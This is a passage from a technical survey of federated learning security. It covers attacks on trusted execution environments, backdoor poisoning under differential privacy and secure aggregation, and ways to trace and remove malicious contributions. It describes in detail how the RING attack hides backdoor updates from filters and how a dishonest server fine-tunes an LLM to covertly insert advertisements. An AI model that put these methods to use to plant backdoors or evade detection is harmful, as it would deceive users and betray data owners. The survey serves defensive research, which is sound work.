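Intel and AMD accept the findings but say that physical attacks fall outside what their products promise. Replying to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities in the public register. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the later attack of that name affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Both companies responded to DDRop by again saying that physical attacks are out of scope.

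A software update could not fully solve the problem. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed this for their attack, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

Intel recommends an optional mode that cryptographically checks memory contents as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but Battering RAM's Intel target was a third-generation Xeon, so owners of those machines would need new hardware to use it. Against DDRop, the mode prevents an attacker from altering another customer's virtual machine, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine.

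The companies treat software attacks differently, because TEEs are supposed to withstand a server owner who controls the software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. The attack misroutes memory traffic while the server starts, so the processor never sets up an important table of access rights but reports that it has. AMD registered the flaw and published firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026), a later attack in the same series, sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, although the protections are again missing.

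A customer can reduce the risk from some software attacks by requiring current firmware and using attestation to check for it. For physical attacks, the customer has to trust whoever controls physical access to the hardware. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre, but it is much less reasonable for networks where anyone can join with their own machine, because the machine's owner is the most likely attacker.

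### Training on protected GPUs and other accelerators

None of the four physical attacks targeted a training run, but two of their results apply directly to training. An attacker who can read a protected virtual machine's memory can read the training data and gradients that pass through it. An attacker who can forge attestation can get the data without reading protected memory. A hospital would check the signed statement, conclude that it was dealing with the agreed training program, and send its records to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could read them.

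GPUs do most of the calculation in training large models, and Nvidia offers a protected mode for them. That mode relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so a stolen Intel key can undermine it, as SecurityWeek also reports. Chuang and colleagues did not have to attack the GPU itself, because they could present an attestation from another computer's Nvidia GPU as their own. They then passed the checks of two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, and ran both without any protection.

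Other accelerators also depend on the main processor. AMD says its fifth-generation EPYC processors and SEV help protect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Google's TPU 8tx. TEE.fail extracted keys from a virtual machine on a processor of that generation. That result doesn't show that Google's service can be attacked, because an attacker would first have to get into the data centre.

A broken trusted execution environment (TEE) could be especially harmful under distributed differential privacy. A server that forges its attestation receives each client's update separately, protected only by the small share of noise that client added.

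Some services now check where a processor is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or that accept only processors on an approved list. Such a list is feasible for a few hospitals that rent servers from one company. It does not help when the server needs to verify that clients ran the right training program on their own machines, because a dishonest client can take as long as it needs to install an interposer.

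## How privacy protections change poisoning and backdoor attacks

Clipping and noise weaken small poisoning attacks, because clipping limits how far one client can move the model and noise overwhelms the effect of a brief attack. But privacy protections can also hide an attack. Noise makes honest and malicious updates look alike, and secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing individual updates. Developers can regain some ability to filter updates, but this requires more computation, more trust in the servers or less privacy. None of the filters stops a server from altering the model itself.

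### What clipping and noise prevent

In plain federated averaging, a malicious client can multiply its update by 100 and outweigh a hundred honest clients. A server that clips every update to a maximum length C prevents this. The attacker can then move the model only a little at a time, and the noise added for differential privacy may mask the effect.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. Limiting each update to a length of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and barely affected accuracy on ordinary digits. Adding a little noise helped further. They called this "weak" differential privacy because the noise was too small to give a useful ε. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) then tested noise that gave a formal guarantee. Both local and central differential privacy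 reduced backdoors more effectively than the other defences they tried, although the loss of accuracy varied.

In more recent measurements, privacy noise weakened a backdoor attack much less when more clients were malicious. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, trained a digit classifier with 30 clients per round, some of which taught it to give a chosen label to any image with a white square near the corner. With two malicious clients and no other defence, 89% of test images with the square received this label if the malicious clients skipped the privacy noise, and 41% did if they added the noise that honest clients used for ε = 5. With six malicious clients, the share was almost 100% without the noise and 97% with it.

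In this experiment, each client added its own noise, so a malicious client could leave it out. An attacker can't avoid noise that a trusted server adds.

### When a steady push outgrows the noise

Suppose that m malicious clients each push the model in the same direction by the full length C in every round. After T rounds they have pushed it by mCT. The server adds noise with standard deviation σC to each sum, but the noise points in a different direction each time and partly cancels. Along the attackers' direction, it adds up to only about σC√T. The ratio of push to noise is therefore

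mCT / (σC√T) = m√T / σ.

With one malicious client and σ = 1, the client's push equals the typical noise after one round and is ten times the typical noise after 100 rounds. For the two to be equal after 100 rounds, the server would need to add ten times as much noise.

The calculation assumes that the attackers take part in every round. In the earlier accounting example, with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, a client that pushed in every step would reach a ratio of 25, but a client chosen for 1% of the steps would reach only 0.25. Random selection therefore limits poisoning as well as privacy loss, provided the attacker cannot influence who is selected.

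The calculation also assumes that honest updates don't counteract the attacker's. They do when honest clients' data contradicts what the attacker is teaching the model, but few honest clients have photos with the attacker's trigger. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors planted by several clients, cites an attack that used 14 malicious clients. After those clients stopped, honest training removed some of the backdoors much faster than others. After 120 rounds of it, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits, 79.5% on small photos and 57.8% on road signs.

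A large ratio doesn't guarantee that a backdoor works, because one attacker among 1,000 clients may stand out clearly from the noise and still move the model too little to change its answers. The formula does imply that a fixed amount of noise per round cannot hold back a persistent attacker indefinitely. For a similar reason, the certified limits described earlier weaken as the number of poisoned records grows.

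### Noise as a disguise

Noise that is small along any one direction can be large overall. If a model has a million parameters and σ is 1, the noise in each coordinate is typically about C, so the whole noise vector has length about 1,000C. A malicious change of length C is tiny by comparison, so a filter that measures the distance between two noisy updates measures almost entirely noise.

Li and colleagues observed that malicious clients' updates pointed in nearly the same direction when no noise was added, which made them easy to group. Adding noise made every pair of updates look almost unrelated, whether the clients were honest or not.

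The RING attack keeps the disguise, but the attackers' noise cancels when their updates are added together. Suppose two malicious clients each want to push a parameter by 1, and honest clients' noise typically has a magnitude of about 30. One attacker adds 30 and the other subtracts 30, so they send 31 and −29. Each number looks like an ordinary noisy value, but the sum is 2, the same as if neither had added noise. Secure aggregation uses the same kind of cancellation to hide honest clients' numbers.

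The attack assumes that honest clients run DP-SGD themselves and that an honest-but-curious server inspects their noisy updates. The attackers control at least two clients in the same round and don't know which filter the server uses. Li and colleagues tested six filters on three image datasets and one set of tweets. In the main experiments, the server chose 30 of 120 clients per round, and 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives success rates for the digit classifier at ε = 5.

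| Server's filter | Attackers add normal noise | Attackers add no noise | Attackers use RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Flame | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSight and Flame removed nearly all the malicious updates without noise, but hardly any of RING's disguised ones. Krum did worse than random selection, keeping 97% of RING's updates but only 42% of the honest ones. RING's attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across all four datasets and six filters, compared with 57.5% for attacks with normal noise and 51.9% for attacks without noise.

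The paper's claim that RING works at any ε is too strong. When honest clients added less noise (ε = 10), the attack's success rate on the digit classifier fell to 11–14% under Krum, Flame and FreqFed, because there was too little noise to hide the attack. Two attackers were also easier to catch than four because their noise vectors were exact opposites, and their success rate under MESAS was 4%. The results on tweets are hard to interpret because the models classified only about 55–67% of ordinary tweets correctly, and guessing would give about 50%. The tests on the two sets of colour photos used ε = 20, which gives almost no formal privacy protection.

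Still, the digit results reveal an awkward conflict. More noise gives honest clients more privacy, and it also gives RING better cover.

Li and colleagues tried several remedies. Discarding updates at random breaks up the attackers' groups, but reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. A strict deadline might exclude clients that have to coordinate, and in one estimate a cutoff of about six seconds would separate them from honest clients. A deadline works only if all clients have similar hardware and connections. Extra noise from the server reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

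RING has no noise to imitate if clients send updates without noise and the server adds noise only after filtering them. But the clients would then have to trust the server again.

### Backdoors planted by the server

A malicious server can change the model after averaging, so it doesn't need to get past any filter. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that runs federated training normally and then secretly fine-tunes the final model to insert advertisements. For example, when a patient asks a medical chatbot to suggest a clinic, the model recommends the advertised one, but it answers other questions as usual.

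The server has no access to the clients' data, and fine-tuning on unsuitable text damages the model. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage by having another language model grade the answers from 0 to 10. An honestly trained medical model scored 7.7. Fine-tuning it on invented questions and answers inserted the advertisement 93% of the time but reduced its score on ordinary questions to 4.7. Using a public medical dataset instead gave a score of 5.8 but inserted the advertisement only 32% of the time.

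The attack therefore uses the clients' updates to find out what their data is about.

1. Recover words: the server uses the updates to identify many of the words in the clients' training text. It doesn't need their order.
2. Write examples: it gives the words to another language model, which writes plausible questions and answers, some with the advertisement.
3. Fine-tune: it trains the final model on this text and releases the result.

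With this text, the advertisement appeared 95% of the time and the score on ordinary questions was 7.4. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on medical, mental health and legal questions, success rates were 88–100% for Llama-3.1 and 75–100% for Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. Using 5% of the updates was enough for a success rate of at least 90% in the settings they tested.

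They also tested four defences.

- Secure aggregation barely helped. The sum alone revealed enough words for a success rate of 98–100%. Only four or six clients took part, however, and a sum over thousands of clients would say less about any one topic.
- Light noise did not stop the advertisements, which still appeared in at least 95% of cases, but it ruined the model. The score of an unpoisoned model fell from 7.7 to 3.7. The noise scale was only 0.0001, far too small for a meaningful ε. With 8 billion parameters, though, even this noise is about nine times as long as the longest permitted update.
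- Measuring how much the final model had changed gave a useful warning. The change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as in a normal round, although a careful attacker could make it smaller.
- Further training by the clients worked best. The success rate fell from 95% to 42% after 40 small training steps on a client's own data, and to 8% after 100 steps, or about 500 question-and-answer pairs.

More noise would not have solved the main problem, because differential privacy limits what the model reveals about the clients' data but does not restrict what the server does to the model afterwards. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server might have easier options, such as editing the model directly or adding hidden instructions to each user's question. To prevent all of these attacks, clients or auditors would need to check that the model in use is the one training produced.

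### What secure aggregation hides from the server

Most filters against malicious clients compare individual updates. Krum, for instance, discards the updates farthest from the others. Secure aggregation hides those updates from the server, as it hid Cleo's false 9,000 in the earlier example. It also prevents the server from taking a median or clipping an update before adding it.

Li and colleagues point out that this disables all six filters they tested and most others in the literature. Attackers also no longer need the noise that RING uses as a disguise, because it cancels in the sum and the server would receive the same total without it.

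The server can still ask clients to clip their updates, but a malicious client can ignore the request. Researchers have proposed several ways to enforce clipping or filter the updates without revealing them.

### Proofs that an update is within bounds

RoFL, a system published by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues in 2021, requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update does not exceed a permitted length. The server rejects any update without a valid proof. The proof must cover every parameter, so the work grows with the size of the model.

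EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) supports a wider range of checks. Clients split their updates into shares, and the other clients help the server verify them. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a round of training for a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds. ELSA (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) moves the checking to two servers that also check each other. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a protocol like this could help against the dishonest server they describe, but they expect it to be resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.

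These proofs enforce the clipping limit used in the calculation that compares a client's push with the noise. They stop a client from multiplying its update by 100, but not from pushing by the permitted amount in every round.

Limiting the length of updates is harder when clients add noise to them. Suppose that 100 clients each add a tenth of the noise needed in the sum, so that σ is 0.1 for each client. With a million parameters, each client's noise is about 100C long. If the proof covers only the update after noise is added, the limit has to be at least 100C, or honest clients would fail. A malicious client that adds no noise could then send an update 100 times as long as clipping allows. To prevent this, the proof must show that the client clipped its update before adding noise and that it generated the noise correctly.

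### Filtering with two servers

Two servers can use multi-party computation to filter updates. Each server holds one share of every update, and together they calculate the distance between any two updates. Clients have to trust the servers not to collude.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation. In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured a private version of Flame for an image model with 11 million parameters. With 32 clients, one round took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, and the servers exchanged about 17,000 GB of data.

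Their own system, ABBR, first shrinks each update to a short summary. Each number in the summary is a sum of all the parameters, with each parameter either added or subtracted at random. Both servers use the same random signs, so each can process its shares without sending messages. For 32 clients, 2,332 numbers replace the 11 million parameters and usually preserve the squared distances between updates to within about 10%. The round then took 133 seconds and used less than 4 GB of traffic. With 128 clients it took about 16 minutes, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of clients.

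The summaries are approximate, so a malicious update can occasionally look closer to the others than an honest one does. To limit the damage, ABBR shrinks any accepted update to the length of the shortest if it is longer than the median. Zhang and colleagues report that ABBR protects almost as well as it would with exact distances.

However, ABBR can't detect malicious updates any better than the filter it runs. Two of its four filters are versions of Krum and Flame, which RING defeated even when the server could read every noisy update. ABBR also assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that both servers follow the protocol.

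### Comparing sums of small groups

A less demanding approach is to divide the clients into groups and reveal only the sum of each group's updates. The server can then compare these sums and discard groups that look suspicious. But discarding a group also removes its honest updates, and a single malicious update is harder to notice when it is added to several honest ones.

The method works well only if most groups are free of attackers. With groups of ten and 1% of clients malicious, about 90% of the groups contain no attacker. With 20% malicious, only about 11% are free of attackers, so the server has no attacker-free majority to compare against. Smaller groups are more likely to be free of attackers, but each sum then reveals more about its members. If the groups change between rounds, the server may also be able to isolate one client's value by subtraction.

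*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) combines groups with two servers in response to a flaw in an earlier design, LSFL. In LSFL, each client adds noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other. Suppose Ann hides her 5 by sending 7 to the first server and 3 to the second, Ben hides his 7 by sending 3 and 11, and Cleo hides her 9 by sending 10 and 8. The average of the hidden numbers is 7.

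To help find outliers, the second server halves each of its numbers, subtracts the average and sends the results to the first server: −5.5, −1.5 and −3. If Cleo tells the first server that her other number was 8, the server can halve it and work out that the average is 4 − (−3) = 7. It can then calculate that Ann's other number was 2 × (−5.5 + 7) = 3, and average that with the 7 it already holds for Ann to get her secret, 5. The first server can find every other client's secret in the same way, with the help of just one dishonest client.

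DSFL uses group sums to avoid this leak and credits or penalizes clients according to how their groups perform. Herath and colleagues report that it adds only 56 milliseconds and about 1 MB of communication per round, and that it keeps models accurate with up to 30% malicious clients. The malicious clients sent random noise or trained on false labels. These attacks make a model visibly worse, so they are easier to detect than a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

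### Testing the combined model

The server or the clients can also test the model after each round, even when individual updates are hidden. Measuring its accuracy on clean data takes little computation and reveals crude attacks, but it misses backdoors.

Neural Cleanse, an older method, searches for small changes to an input that make the model give a particular label. The defender can then use these changes to repair the model. Lian and colleagues tested it on backdoors whose trigger the attackers had split into four pieces, with each malicious client training on one. The repair weakened the backdoor's response to single pieces as well as to the full trigger. But when the pieces were in the corners of the image, the split-trigger backdoor's success rate after the repair was 23 percentage points higher than that of a backdoor trained on the complete trigger.

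A defender who tests only the full trigger can also misjudge such a model. In these experiments, the best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the whole trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. A test of the finished model can therefore show that something is wrong, but not which client caused it.

### How many clients an attacker controls

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that research exaggerates the danger of poisoning by assuming attackers control too many clients. They considered about 0.1% a realistic maximum in a network of millions of phones, and found that simple, lightweight defences were enough at that level. Their experiments concerned attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy, which usually need more influence than a backdoor.

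Later work supports their view that the number of attackers matters. Lian and colleagues ran 875 training experiments to learn why backdoors split among several clients had seemed so effective. Earlier studies had compared one attacker who had the whole trigger to four attackers who each had a piece of it. When Lian and colleagues gave every attacker the whole trigger, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. When the number of attackers stayed the same, splitting the trigger among them had a much smaller effect and sometimes weakened the attack.

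The number of malicious updates that reach the model matters most. In one setting, a single attacker who took part four times came within about six percentage points of four attackers. Yet most of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report only the share of malicious clients, not how often those clients took part. The original split-trigger experiments on images forced all the attackers into every round of the repeated attack, which could not happen by chance in a large phone network.

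RING also becomes less effective when fewer clients are malicious. When Li and colleagues selected clients at random, its success rate was above 97% with 20% malicious clients and 81–98% with 10%. With 5%, it was lower and varied more between filters, partly because the attackers were selected together less often. If only 0.1% of clients were malicious and the server chose 30 per round, at least two attackers would be selected together about once in 2,300 rounds. With 1,000 clients per round, this would happen in about a quarter of rounds, but in those rounds the attackers would usually supply only two or three of the 1,000 updates.

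For phone networks, the 2025 and 2026 results don't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues. The newer defences were tested or designed against far more powerful attackers than those Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed, with up to 30% of clients malicious in DSFL's tests and almost half in ABBR's design. But the 0.1% figure depends on how hard it is to add fake clients, because an attacker who can easily register Sybils is not limited to compromised phones.

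The argument is much weaker for small groups of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together, one dishonest or hacked hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. After 100 rounds with σ = 1, its push would be ten times as large as the noise. A malicious server can also plant a backdoor without controlling any clients.

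## Tracing an attack when the evidence is hidden

Investigators can often trace a poisoning attack to its source if they can read the training data or each client's updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so investigators have to work from the summed updates or from evidence that the system was designed to preserve. Preserving more evidence usually reduces privacy.

### What an investigator needs

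Suppose a hospital's model classifies a tumour as harmless whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the scan. An investigator would want to know which training examples or updates caused this, who supplied them, when they entered training, and how to undo their effect. The investigation usually starts from a scan the model misclassified.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) points out that finding the poisoned examples does not by itself identify who supplied them. Identifying the supplier also requires provenance records, which show where each example came from. Even then, the supplier may be another victim, such as the owner of a hacked phone.

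The table shows what evidence the organisation running the training can keep.

| Type of training | Training data | Each contributor's gradients or updates | Intermediate models and participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training, with or without DP-SGD | Readable | Can be recalculated from the data and stored models | Can be logged |
| Plain federated learning | Stays with the clients | Readable if the server stores them | Can be logged |
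| Federated learning with local differential privacy | Stays with the clients | Only with each client's noise | Can be logged |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Stays with the clients | Never readable on the server, which gets only the sum | Can be logged |
| Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation | Only as ciphertexts or shares | Only as ciphertexts or shares | Participants can be logged, but the models may be hidden too |
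| TEE | Readable only inside the protected region | Readable only inside the protected region | Depends on what the program releases |

### Differential privacy with and without the logs

When ε is small, an investigator who has only a differentially private model can't reliably tell whether a particular record was in the training data, just as a membership attacker can't. This limit is weaker for groups of records, so a backdoor that depends on a hundred of them may be obvious from the model's behaviour. The investigator still couldn't reliably tell whether one particular record was among the hundred.

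An organisation that trained a model with DP-SGD can still examine individual records for signs of an attack if it kept the data and logs. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient sum but doesn't change the training data, so an investigator can recalculate any record's gradient without the noise. However, the reported ε doesn't cover these logs or anything the investigator publishes from them. Storing the random number generator's state would be especially risky because it reveals the noise.

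Under local differential privacy, the server's logs are noisy. But an investigator who has an attack input knows which direction in the model to examine, unlike a filter during training. Suppose a malicious client pushes the model by the clipping length C in that direction in each of 150 stored rounds, and each update has noise with standard deviation C (σ = 1). The pushes add up to 150C, while the noise in that direction adds up to only about 12C. Real attacks would be harder to detect because only part of each update would point in that direction.

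### Finding poisoned examples in readable data

Shan and colleagues trace an attack by making the model approximately forget groups of training examples.

1. Group: the tool groups examples that have similar effects on the model's parameters.
2. Forget: it adjusts the model to remove most of one group's influence.
3. Check: if the model still makes the attacker's chosen error, the tool clears that group. It then regroups the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can't clear any more.

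In one test on CIFAR-10, the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09, meaning it gave that answer confidently. Forgetting a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02, while forgetting a poisoned group raised it to 6.91.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 errors to trace in each. At least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. In a test with eyeglasses as the trigger, removing the poisoned examples it missed reduced the attack's success by only 0.08%. Tracing took about 20 minutes for one attack on CIFAR-10 and more than three hours for one on ImageNet.

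Working with groups of examples matters because one poisoned example usually has little effect. An older method that estimates each example's influence separately scored below 69% on both measures in a simple CIFAR-10 test.

The tool needs the model and all the training data in readable form, so it can't work on a server that receives only updates, sums or ciphertexts. An organisation that uses central DP-SGD has the necessary access, but these experiments don't show how well the method works on models trained with noise.

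### Finding malicious clients from stored updates

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to trace malicious clients using their updates instead of their data. During training, the server stores the model and every client's update from some of the rounds. After someone finds an attack input, the server calculates how much each client's updates lowered the model's loss on that input when the attacker's chosen answer is treated as correct.

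For example, suppose the model has two parameters and the gradient of that loss is (−2, 1). An update of (0.3, −0.1) changes the loss by about −2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.7, so the client scores 0.7. An update of (0.1, 0.2) changes it by about 0, so that client scores 0. The server adds up each client's scores over the stored rounds, weighted by the learning rate.

Honest clients can also score highly. If the attacker wants trucks labelled as birds, an honest client with mostly bird photos may also push the model towards answering "bird". The server therefore also scores a random image labelled "bird". The honest client tends to score highly on both, while the malicious client scores highly mainly on the attack input. In one CIFAR-10 test, the server falsely accused 10 of 80 honest clients when it used only the attack input, and none when it added the random image.

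The main experiments covered three attacks on five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. The method classified at least 95% of clients correctly in every case. A detector that ran during training and had no attack input classified only 40% of clients correctly in one CIFAR-10 test.

Attackers can hide by attacking less often, but this also weakens the attack. When each malicious client attacked in a random 20% of rounds, the method missed 35% of the malicious clients, and the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. The method doesn't work for attacks that only make the model less accurate, because they don't target a particular input.

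The results may not carry over to large phone networks. Jia and colleagues tested only attacks in which at least 10% of clients were malicious, and a phone that takes part only once leaves little evidence. In one test, the method wrongly flagged two honest clients, or 2.5% of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 25,000 in a network with a million honest clients.

Storage is another constraint. Keeping the updates of 100 clients from 150 rounds took about 15 GB for a small image model. For a model with a billion parameters stored at four bytes each, the same number of updates would take about 60,000 GB. Anyone who stole the archive could also try to reconstruct the clients' data from it.

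The method needs each client's readable update, so it does not work as designed under secure aggregation. It also assumes an honest server, because a server that planted the backdoor could forge the archive to blame a client.

### Tracing under multi-party computation

Investigators can sometimes trace an attack without reading the training data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies training in which data owners split their data into shares among several servers. The servers use multi-party computation to compare the gradient of the attack input with the gradient of every training example. They score each owner by averaging the similarities of its closest examples (32 in the main image tests). They reveal only the owners' scores, because scores for individual examples could help someone infer whether an example was in the training data.

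An earlier system, Camel, made the model forget one owner's data at a time and checked whether the error disappeared. An attacker can defeat this by giving the same poison to two owners. When the model forgets one owner's data, the other's copy keeps the backdoor working, so both owners look innocent. UTrace avoids this problem because duplicating the poison does not reduce a gradient's similarity to the attack input.

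The table shows what share of malicious owners UTrace identified on CIFAR-10. There were ten owners, and the threshold for accusing them was meant to limit false accusations to 0.1%.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: visible trigger and wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation: wrong labels for similar photos | 72% | 24% |
| Witches' Brew: tiny changes, correct labels, one target photo | 50% | 0% |
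| Sleeper Agent: tiny changes, correct labels, a trigger | 35% | 0.2% |

The scores can still provide a lead when they are too weak to support an accusation. In the Witches' Brew tests, a malicious owner always ranked first, even when no owner's score passed the threshold. An investigator could start with that owner and look for other evidence.

The servers prepare the gradients during training and keep the results as shares, so the owners can delete their data afterwards. For CIFAR-10, this took 374 hours with servers that follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that cheat. With servers that follow the protocol, each trace then took about 45 seconds on a fast local network and nearly two hours over a simulated long-distance connection. With protection against cheating, each trace took about 200 seconds and more than six hours.

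Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports the error is honest. A dishonest person could submit misleading inputs to incriminate an owner. They might also submit a patient's record to find out which hospital has similar data, so the system would need to control who can request a trace.

UTrace works because the servers hold shares of all the training data. With ordinary secure aggregation, the server has no such shares, so UTrace's running times don't show how much secure aggregation would slow an investigation. The other tracing experiments described here don't measure this either.

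### Narrowing the search with sums

The server can still get some evidence from a sum of updates. In the example with two parameters, secure aggregation would show the server only the total, (0.4, 0.1). The total's score is 0.7, which is the sum of the two clients' scores. The server could look for rounds where this score is unusually high and check which clients took part. Jia and colleagues did not test this, and it would be less precise than their method, which scales every update to the same length before scoring it.

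If each round includes 10 randomly chosen clients out of 1,000 and only one client is malicious, the first suspicious round leaves ten suspects. Each of the nine honest suspects has about a 1% chance of also appearing in a second suspicious round, so two rounds would often identify the attacker. But this requires the attacker to take part at least twice and the attack to stand out in the sum of the clients' updates. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, the list of participants never changes, so comparing the sums can't show which hospital is responsible. With many attackers, almost every round would be suspicious.

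*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024) limits attacks during training by adjusting how likely each client is to participate. Clients test each new model on their own data and report its loss. If the average loss rises by more than 25%, the server restores the last approved model and cuts every participant's reputation by 15%. Clients with low reputations are less likely to be selected, but honest ones can regain their reputation by taking part in successful rounds.

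This approach needs no individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation. In a test with 12 clients, one of which sent random noise, the model still reached nearly 80% accuracy. The test does not show that the method can detect a backdoor, which may leave the average loss unchanged. Malicious clients could also report false losses. The method also reveals every client's loss to the server.

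Comparing sums reduces privacy because subtracting one total from another can isolate an honest client's contribution as easily as an attacker's. Keeping the same clients together in every round prevents this, but the investigator then can't narrow the search.

### Removing a client's influence

The most dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the malicious clients. In one test, Jia and colleagues' method missed 10% of these clients, but retraining without the ones it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and slightly raised accuracy. Retraining needs no stored updates, but the honest clients have to take part again.

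Federated unlearning tries to remove a client's influence with less work than retraining from scratch. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a method that subtracts a malicious client's stored updates from the final model. The result is approximate because those updates also changed the models that honest clients trained in later rounds. FedRecover instead goes back to the initial model and uses all clients' stored updates to estimate what the honest clients would have sent if the malicious client had never taken part.

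More recent methods also rely on stored updates. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) averages the malicious clients' recent updates to estimate the direction in which they pushed the model. It then uses a small substitute dataset to construct changes that reverse their influence. The server must have stored each client's updates before it detected the attack, so this method doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

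Attackers who escape detection can also interfere with the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes malicious clients that send harmful updates while the server is removing another client's influence from the model. Its defence compares the server's estimates with the stored updates and rejects any estimate that differs too much, so it also depends on an archive of individual updates.

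*Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) protects archived updates by splitting each one into shares between two servers. To save work, the servers use only the rounds that seem most relevant when they calculate the repaired model through multi-party computation. Neither server can read an update on its own, but together they could read them all. The design also assumes that both servers follow the protocol.

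A server that sees only sums of client updates can restore a model from before the malicious client joined, if it saved that model and knows when the client joined. Restoring it discards all later training, including the honest clients' contributions. If the server doesn't know which client was malicious, that client may rejoin and plant the backdoor again.

### Commitments and opening by agreement

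A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Cleo could combine her 9 with a long random number, calculate a short code from them, and sign the code. Nobody can work out the 9 from the code, and she can't later claim that the number was 10. If an investigation starts, she reveals both numbers and anyone can check them against the code.

This alone would not have caught her, because she could have committed to 9 and submitted 9,000. She also needs to attach a zero-knowledge proof that the two values match. Even then, she could later refuse to reveal her numbers or claim to have lost them.

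Researchers have designed similar records for other kinds of training. In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), data holders commit to their training data, and the computers that train the model commit to the model and the randomness they used. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes commitments to the data and model, with a proof that training on that data produced that model. The developer can later answer an auditor's question and prove the answer correct. The data and parameters stay secret, but the model's architecture becomes public and each answer reveals some information.

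A system could let several other parties jointly open the update of a client who refuses to cooperate. Secure aggregation already has most of the parts this needs. If Cleo signs her masked message and the server keeps it, the clients who hold shares of her secrets can rebuild her masks and recover her 9. In the full protocol, they would have to reveal both her private mask and her pairwise masks, and the normal rules forbid revealing both.

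Letting clients agree to open an individual update by combining their secret shares removes the assurance that nobody will ever read one. Clients would have to keep the shares for months, and a group large enough to open a suspected attacker's update could open an honest client's too. Hackers could steal the shares, or a court could order their holders to use them. Deleting the shares after a fixed period would reduce the risk, but a backdoor can stay hidden until after they are gone.

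The parties could instead use multi-party computation to calculate Cleo's score on the attack input and reveal only that score. This would expose much less than sharing her full update, which someone might be able to use to reconstruct her data. But it would take more computation, and repeating the calculation for different inputs could still reveal what her data contains.

### Logs that show tampering

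An investigator needs to know that nobody has rewritten the records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Clients or an independent organisation must keep copies of recent fingerprints, because otherwise the server could rebuild the whole log undetected after an attack.

For federated training, such a log could record the participants, the software version, each model's fingerprint, and the clients' signed commitments. These records would show when a suspect took part and whether clients received different models. They would not show what a client's hidden update contained, and protecting the log from tampering would not correct entries that were false when recorded.

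The log can reveal sensitive information. A list of participants might show which clinics treat a rare disease, and combining it with each round's sum could let a reader isolate one clinic's update. Publishing only the fingerprints avoids this, but investigators then need someone to keep the full records and give them access.

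## What deployed systems and official guidance show

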